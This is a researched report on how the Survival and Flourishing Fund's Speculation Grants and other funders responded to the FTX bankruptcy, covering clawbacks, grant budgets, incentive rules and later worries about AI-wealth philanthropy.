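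On November 19, eight days after the bankruptcy, Topos Institute announced in its *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022) that it had begun returning its full $30,000 FTX grant, without waiting for a demand. FTX had awarded the money that August towards a retreat planned for January 2023, and Topos had never received any other money from the foundation. SFF's $653,000 would have covered the retreat many times over, but Topos could probably have coped with a $30,000 loss without it.

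The estate's two-year deadline to sue passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explained that grantees were probably safe after that, unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an extension of the deadline. A letter demanding repayment did not count as a lawsuit. For recipients such as CEEALAR, the risk of a clawback therefore lasted longer than the period SFF's money was meant to cover.

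Van Nostrand decided to give back what she had left even after the deadline. She had spent most of her $33,000 on her own salary and on researchers she was trying out. She thought people should keep what they had earned, but she did not think she had earned the remaining 20%. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* she described emailing the estate for months without a reply. If it still didn't answer, she planned to give the money to Feeding America, a network of food banks, partly because FTX had never shown much interest in American poverty.

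## How did SFF, its Recommenders and Tallinn respond to the shortfall?

In late 2022 Tallinn announced that he had doubled the budgets for Speculation Grants in response to FTX's collapse. The forum post about the increase invited Future Fund grantees to apply. Neither SFF nor the Recommenders seem to have announced any change to the round already under way.

### Bigger budgets for fast grants

The Speculation Grants programme was less than a year old. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of its first Speculators, wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to pass on to charities more or less as he saw fit. About 20 people with $200,000 each would account for the programme's original $4 million.

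The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, online by December 9, 2022, gives the combined budget as about $10 million, still for about 20 people. Doubling $4 million gives only $8 million. The budgets may have grown to $5 million before Tallinn doubled them, or he may have added more on top, but nobody seems to have published the calculation.

SFF wrote that post because many organisations had recently emailed to ask about fast funding, and it had never advertised the programme on the effective altruism forum. The programme accepted requests all year, which helped charities that discovered a shortfall in November, too late for the round's own fast grants. SFF still funded only charities and the projects they hosted. One commenter suggested Rethink Priorities, a research charity, as a possible host.

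Another commenter understood the plan to mean that Tallinn was letting Speculators hand out more of the next round's money early, rather than enlarging the main budget. That fits SFF's practice of deducting fast grants from the round's awards, although the total still rises when a Speculator gives more than the Recommenders would have.

Early money can help a charity a lot if it would otherwise lay off its staff in January. But the charity also needs to know how long that money must last. Someone asked SFF for even a rough guess at when the next ordinary round would be, and SFF does not seem to have answered publicly.

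Commenters mostly welcomed the doubling. One thought that organisations working on the long-term future should plan for less money in the years ahead, but that covering their immediate obligations was worthwhile. If few good applicants appeared, SFF could spend what it would in a normal year.

Another commenter worried about fairness to those who had kept away from FTX, some of whom may have avoided its money because they knew something bad about Bankman-Fried or had judged the business correctly. The commenter wanted donors to reward them somewhat, and thought it would be bad for the community if they ended up worse off than the people who had taken the money. This argument fits cases like Our World in Data, which had turned down the Future Fund's money and would have received nothing from a fund reserved for FTX's victims.

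The argument is reasonable but hard to apply. Many organisations had no FTX money because they never asked or because the Future Fund rejected them, and after the collapse anyone could claim to have had doubts. SFF at least left the programme open to charities with no FTX connection, so a Speculator could choose to reward good judgement.

### The other emergency funds

Open Philanthropy published its own call, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, on November 16, five days after the bankruptcy filing. It covered work on pandemics, AI risk and building the effective altruism community. Individuals could apply, and so could organisations with plenty of runway. The form was short, and Open Philanthropy at first told applicants to attach what they had sent to the Future Fund instead of writing anything new.

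Open Philanthropy planned to judge these applications by its usual standard, while giving some weight to stability. It expected that standard to rise, as Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had written on November 10 in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, but he said it did not yet know by how much. Open Philanthropy could therefore reject a charity that had met the Future Fund's standard, and it warned in the call that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of applicants. Five months later somebody asked how many grants had resulted, but there seems to be no public answer.

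Open Philanthropy also said it did not expect to insure grantees against clawbacks. One commenter pointed out that such insurance could backfire, because a creditor is more likely to sue a small charity if a rich donor has promised to pay. Tallinn's later help paying Lightcone's settlement avoided this problem because FTX's estate had already brought its claim.

Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, acted even sooner, announcing an emergency fund on November 13 for FTX grantees who needed less than $10,000 to get by. Even the smallest Speculation Grant in SFF's 2022-H2 list was larger than that. Nonlinear could help with someone's rent and SFF could keep a small organisation running for some months, but neither was set up to replace a multimillion-dollar grant.

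### What a Speculator gains from a good grant

Speculators are volunteers who never receive the money themselves, but SFF lets them direct more of it if they choose well. In SFF's hypothetical example, a Speculator named Alice has a budget of $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute. That leaves her with $150,000 plus an "impact future", which is a later adjustment to her budget whose size depends on what the next round's Recommenders think of the grant.

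The Recommenders' values go into a special run of the S-process software, which counts the most valuable dollar Tallinn grants in the round as worth exactly $1 and measures every other dollar against it. Tallinn then chooses a total sum to return to the Speculators. In SFF's example, Alice's $50,000 is valued at $33,000, and Tallinn returns three times the combined value of all the Speculators' grants. Alice therefore receives 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

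In general, a grant earns V × B / T, where V is its value in best dollars, T is the value of all the Speculation Grants under review, and B is the total that Tallinn chose. If B is three times T, Alice breaks even when the Recommenders value her grant at about $16,700. If they value it at $5,000, she ends with $165,000. If Alice is also a Recommender in the round, the software excludes her scores when calculating her grant's value.

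A Speculator who wants a bigger budget has to guess what the next Recommenders will like, and in an emergency that may not be the charity that most needs help. Suppose two charities do equally good work, but one has a year's runway and the other would close by Christmas without a grant. If the Recommenders look only at the quality of the work, a grant to either earns the Speculator the same amount. Rescuing the second charity could earn less if it has found another donor by spring and no longer seems to need much. In its description, SFF doesn't tell Recommenders how to treat such a case, though it does tell Speculators that they are free to back things the round is unlikely to value.

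The rule also favours small grants, because the first dollars to an organisation are usually worth more than later ones. That suits a crisis in which many charities each need a few months' money, but it gives a Speculator little reason to replace one large grant.

A commenter on SFF's December post saw a more serious problem. A Speculator could expect to gain by funding a project that would probably do harm but had a 10% chance of looking, by the next round, far better than all the other Speculation Grants combined. If a grant's value can't go below zero, the Speculator loses only the budget spent when the project turns out badly. With made-up numbers, a $50,000 grant that has a 10% chance of winning almost all of a $1 million pot returns nearly $100,000 on average. This is possible because every grant is measured against the best dollar, so one outstanding grant pushes all the other scores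 towards zero.

The temptation is greatest when no other Speculator will back the project, because then there is nobody to share the winnings with. The commenter connected this with the "unilateralist's curse", where the most optimistic person decides because any one of many people can act alone. Zvi had made much the same complaint about the main S-process.

SFF does not seem to have replied publicly. It expects Speculators to tell one another about their decisions, warns that a badly judged grant can hurt a Speculator's reputation, and keeps the right to change the settlement rules. These protections are fairly weak, and Speculators may share their decisions too late to stop a grant. The objection is right about the incentive, but how much it matters depends on whether volunteers care enough about their budgets to gamble with them. Larger budgets put more money at risk in any such gamble.

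### Did the main round give more because of FTX?

These figures from SFF's announcements page allow the round's $2 million overshoot to be compared with the rest of the fund's record.

| Round | Estimate | Total | Compared with the top of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | $1–2 million | $2.01 million | About equal |
| 2020-H1 | $0.8–1.5 million | $1.82 million | 21% above |
| 2020-H2 | $2.5–3 million | $3.625 million | 21% above |
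| 2021-H1 | $9–10 million | $9.756 million | Within the range |
| 2021-H2 | $8–12 million | $9.609 million | Within the range |
| 2022-H1 | $5–10 million | $8.063 million | Within the range |
| 2022-H2 | $8 million | $10 million | 25% above |
| 2023-H1 | $10 million | $21 million | 110% above |
| 2023-H2 | $9–21 million | $21.29 million | 1% above |
| 2024 | $5–15 million | $19.86 million | 32% above |

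SFF never gave less than the bottom of its stated range and often gave more than the top, so the 25% overshoot in 2022-H2 was not unusual. The overshoot also looks larger than it is because SFF stated a single figure, $8 million, for that round and a range for most others. The 2022-H1 range extended a third above and below its midpoint. The same margin around $8 million would give a range of about $5.3 million to $10.7 million, which includes the actual total.

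The FTX collapse may still have affected the round. Tallinn could, for example, have planned to give $8 million and added $2 million after seeing the news. But the totals would look much the same if the Recommenders had simply liked the applications.

The Recommenders could settle much of this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets each of them publish the first and final versions of their own numbers, provided they protect anonymous colleagues and applicants' privacy. A sharp rise for charities with FTX money between the two versions would be good evidence of a response. Hay, Vance and Garrabrant do not seem to have published their numbers or explained their reasoning. No Recommender publicly disowned a grant, but this is not evidence either way, because a Recommender could have allowed generously for FTX losses, or not at all, without anyone objecting.

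### The money in the next round

SFF exceeded its estimate by much more in SFF-2023-H1. It lists the call for applications under 2023, so it apparently estimated $10 million when it already knew about FTX. That estimate supports the commenter who thought the main budget wasn't growing, but SFF then distributed more than twice as much.

This time, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) names the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, as a Funder alongside Tallinn. The announcement does not break down the grants by Funder or explain the increase. The second donor could account for much of it, as could better applications or a wish to make up for the loss of the Future Fund.

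In the following round, 2023-H2, SFF's total was again about $21 million, but $9.62 million of that came through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn asked SFF to include. Without it the total was $11.67 million. The S-process total was therefore unusually large in the first half of 2023 and then returned to near its old size. Either a one-off response to FTX or a one-off contribution from the Future of Life Institute would produce that pattern.

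Eleven of the 30 awards in 2023-H1 included Speculation Grants.

| Recipient | Speculation Grant | Round's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Church Lab Meiosis Team | $401,000 | $700,000 |
| FAR AI Labs | $380,000 | $1,063,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $315,000 | $116,000 |
| PIBBSS | $200,000 | $460,000 |
| FAR AI | $170,000 | $2,028,000 |
| AI Governance Project, Center for Strategic and International Studies | $155,000 | $291,000 |
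| BERI-CHAI Collaboration | $150,000 | $631,000 |
| AI Objectives Institute | $140,000 | $492,000 |
| Roman Yampolskiy's research group, University of Louisville | $115,000 | $274,000 |
| Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | $75,000 | $379,000 |
| Topos Institute | $69,000 | $69,000 |
| Total | $2,170,000 | $6,503,000 |

The total is more than three times the $667,000 in the 2022-H2 list, but these grants' share of the whole round rose less, from about 7% to between 10% and 11%. Speculators brought forward more of the next round's money, but still only a modest part of it. SFF gives no dates for these grants, and some may have been made before the bankruptcy.

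SFF does not identify which of the eleven had lost FTX money. Topos is the clearest case, since it had just started returning its $30,000. Its fast grant was more than twice that, and it got nothing more from the round. The BERI-CHAI collaboration got $150,000 through BERI, and GovAI got $315,000 through Effective Ventures. Both hosts later repaid FTX money, but that doesn't show that these projects had lost any. GovAI's grant was $199,000 more than the amount recommended in the round, so the Speculator's decision gave GovAI extra money as well as getting money to it sooner.

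Lightcone, which ran out of money in early 2023, has no Speculation Grant in the list, so it had to rely on its main award of $1.733 million. The Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received $3.247 million, the largest award of the round. Lightcone, the Alignment Research Center and Topos are the only three of the previous round's nine known FTX grantees to appear again. The other six may not have applied so soon after receiving money.

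Applicants without a fast grant had a long wait. *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* (Austin, 2023) reproduced the newly published list on April 30, more than five months after FTX's bankruptcy. That early version lacks PIBBSS's award and GovAI's Speculation Grant, so SFF must have added both later.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's separate list of early Speculation Grants includes grants of $50,000 and $25,000 to another affected charity, 1Day Sooner, which was holding unspent FTX money. These entries are also undated, and the page still gives the combined budget as $4 million, so the grants may well predate the collapse.

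The Speculation Grants on these three lists total about $4.5 million. The $10 million budget was a limit on what Speculators could approve, not the amount of help FTX's grantees received.

### Speculation Grants since 2022

By February 2025 the programme had about 40 Speculators and $20 million. SFF said the typical budget was $400,000, twice what Aaronson had started with.

Speculation Grants have also become the normal way into the main round. In 2022 a charity could apply to the round without one, but an applicant now needs one to be sure that the Recommenders will consider it. A Recommender can still add an application directly, but over 95% of the applications that Recommenders evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. Speculators do much of the initial screening as well as handling urgent cases. SFF has not attributed this change to FTX, and growth in the number of applications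 would be enough to explain it.

Since 2025 SFF has also made some awards as matching pledges, in which a Funder promises to add, say, two dollars for each dollar that a charity raises elsewhere. SFF hopes this will make charities less dependent on its Funders. In 2026 Tallinn was again the sole Funder of the main round, which SFF expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million.

Some people in the field now worry about a crash in AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz both had a lot of their wealth tied to AI, but gave no figures.

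New donors would probably be exposed too. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Stan objected that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' share prices. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

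The FTX collapse is an imperfect comparison for a fall in AI shares. Donors can sell shares in a listed company before the price falls, and an ordinary market crash wouldn't expose charities to clawbacks. But a fall in AI shares might hit several donors at once, whereas in 2022 one large donor failed while Tallinn and Open Philanthropy could still give. One of Chen's respondents thought this might be tolerable, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That may be true for the field as a whole, but it wouldn't help a charity that had already hired people because it was counting on a promised grant.
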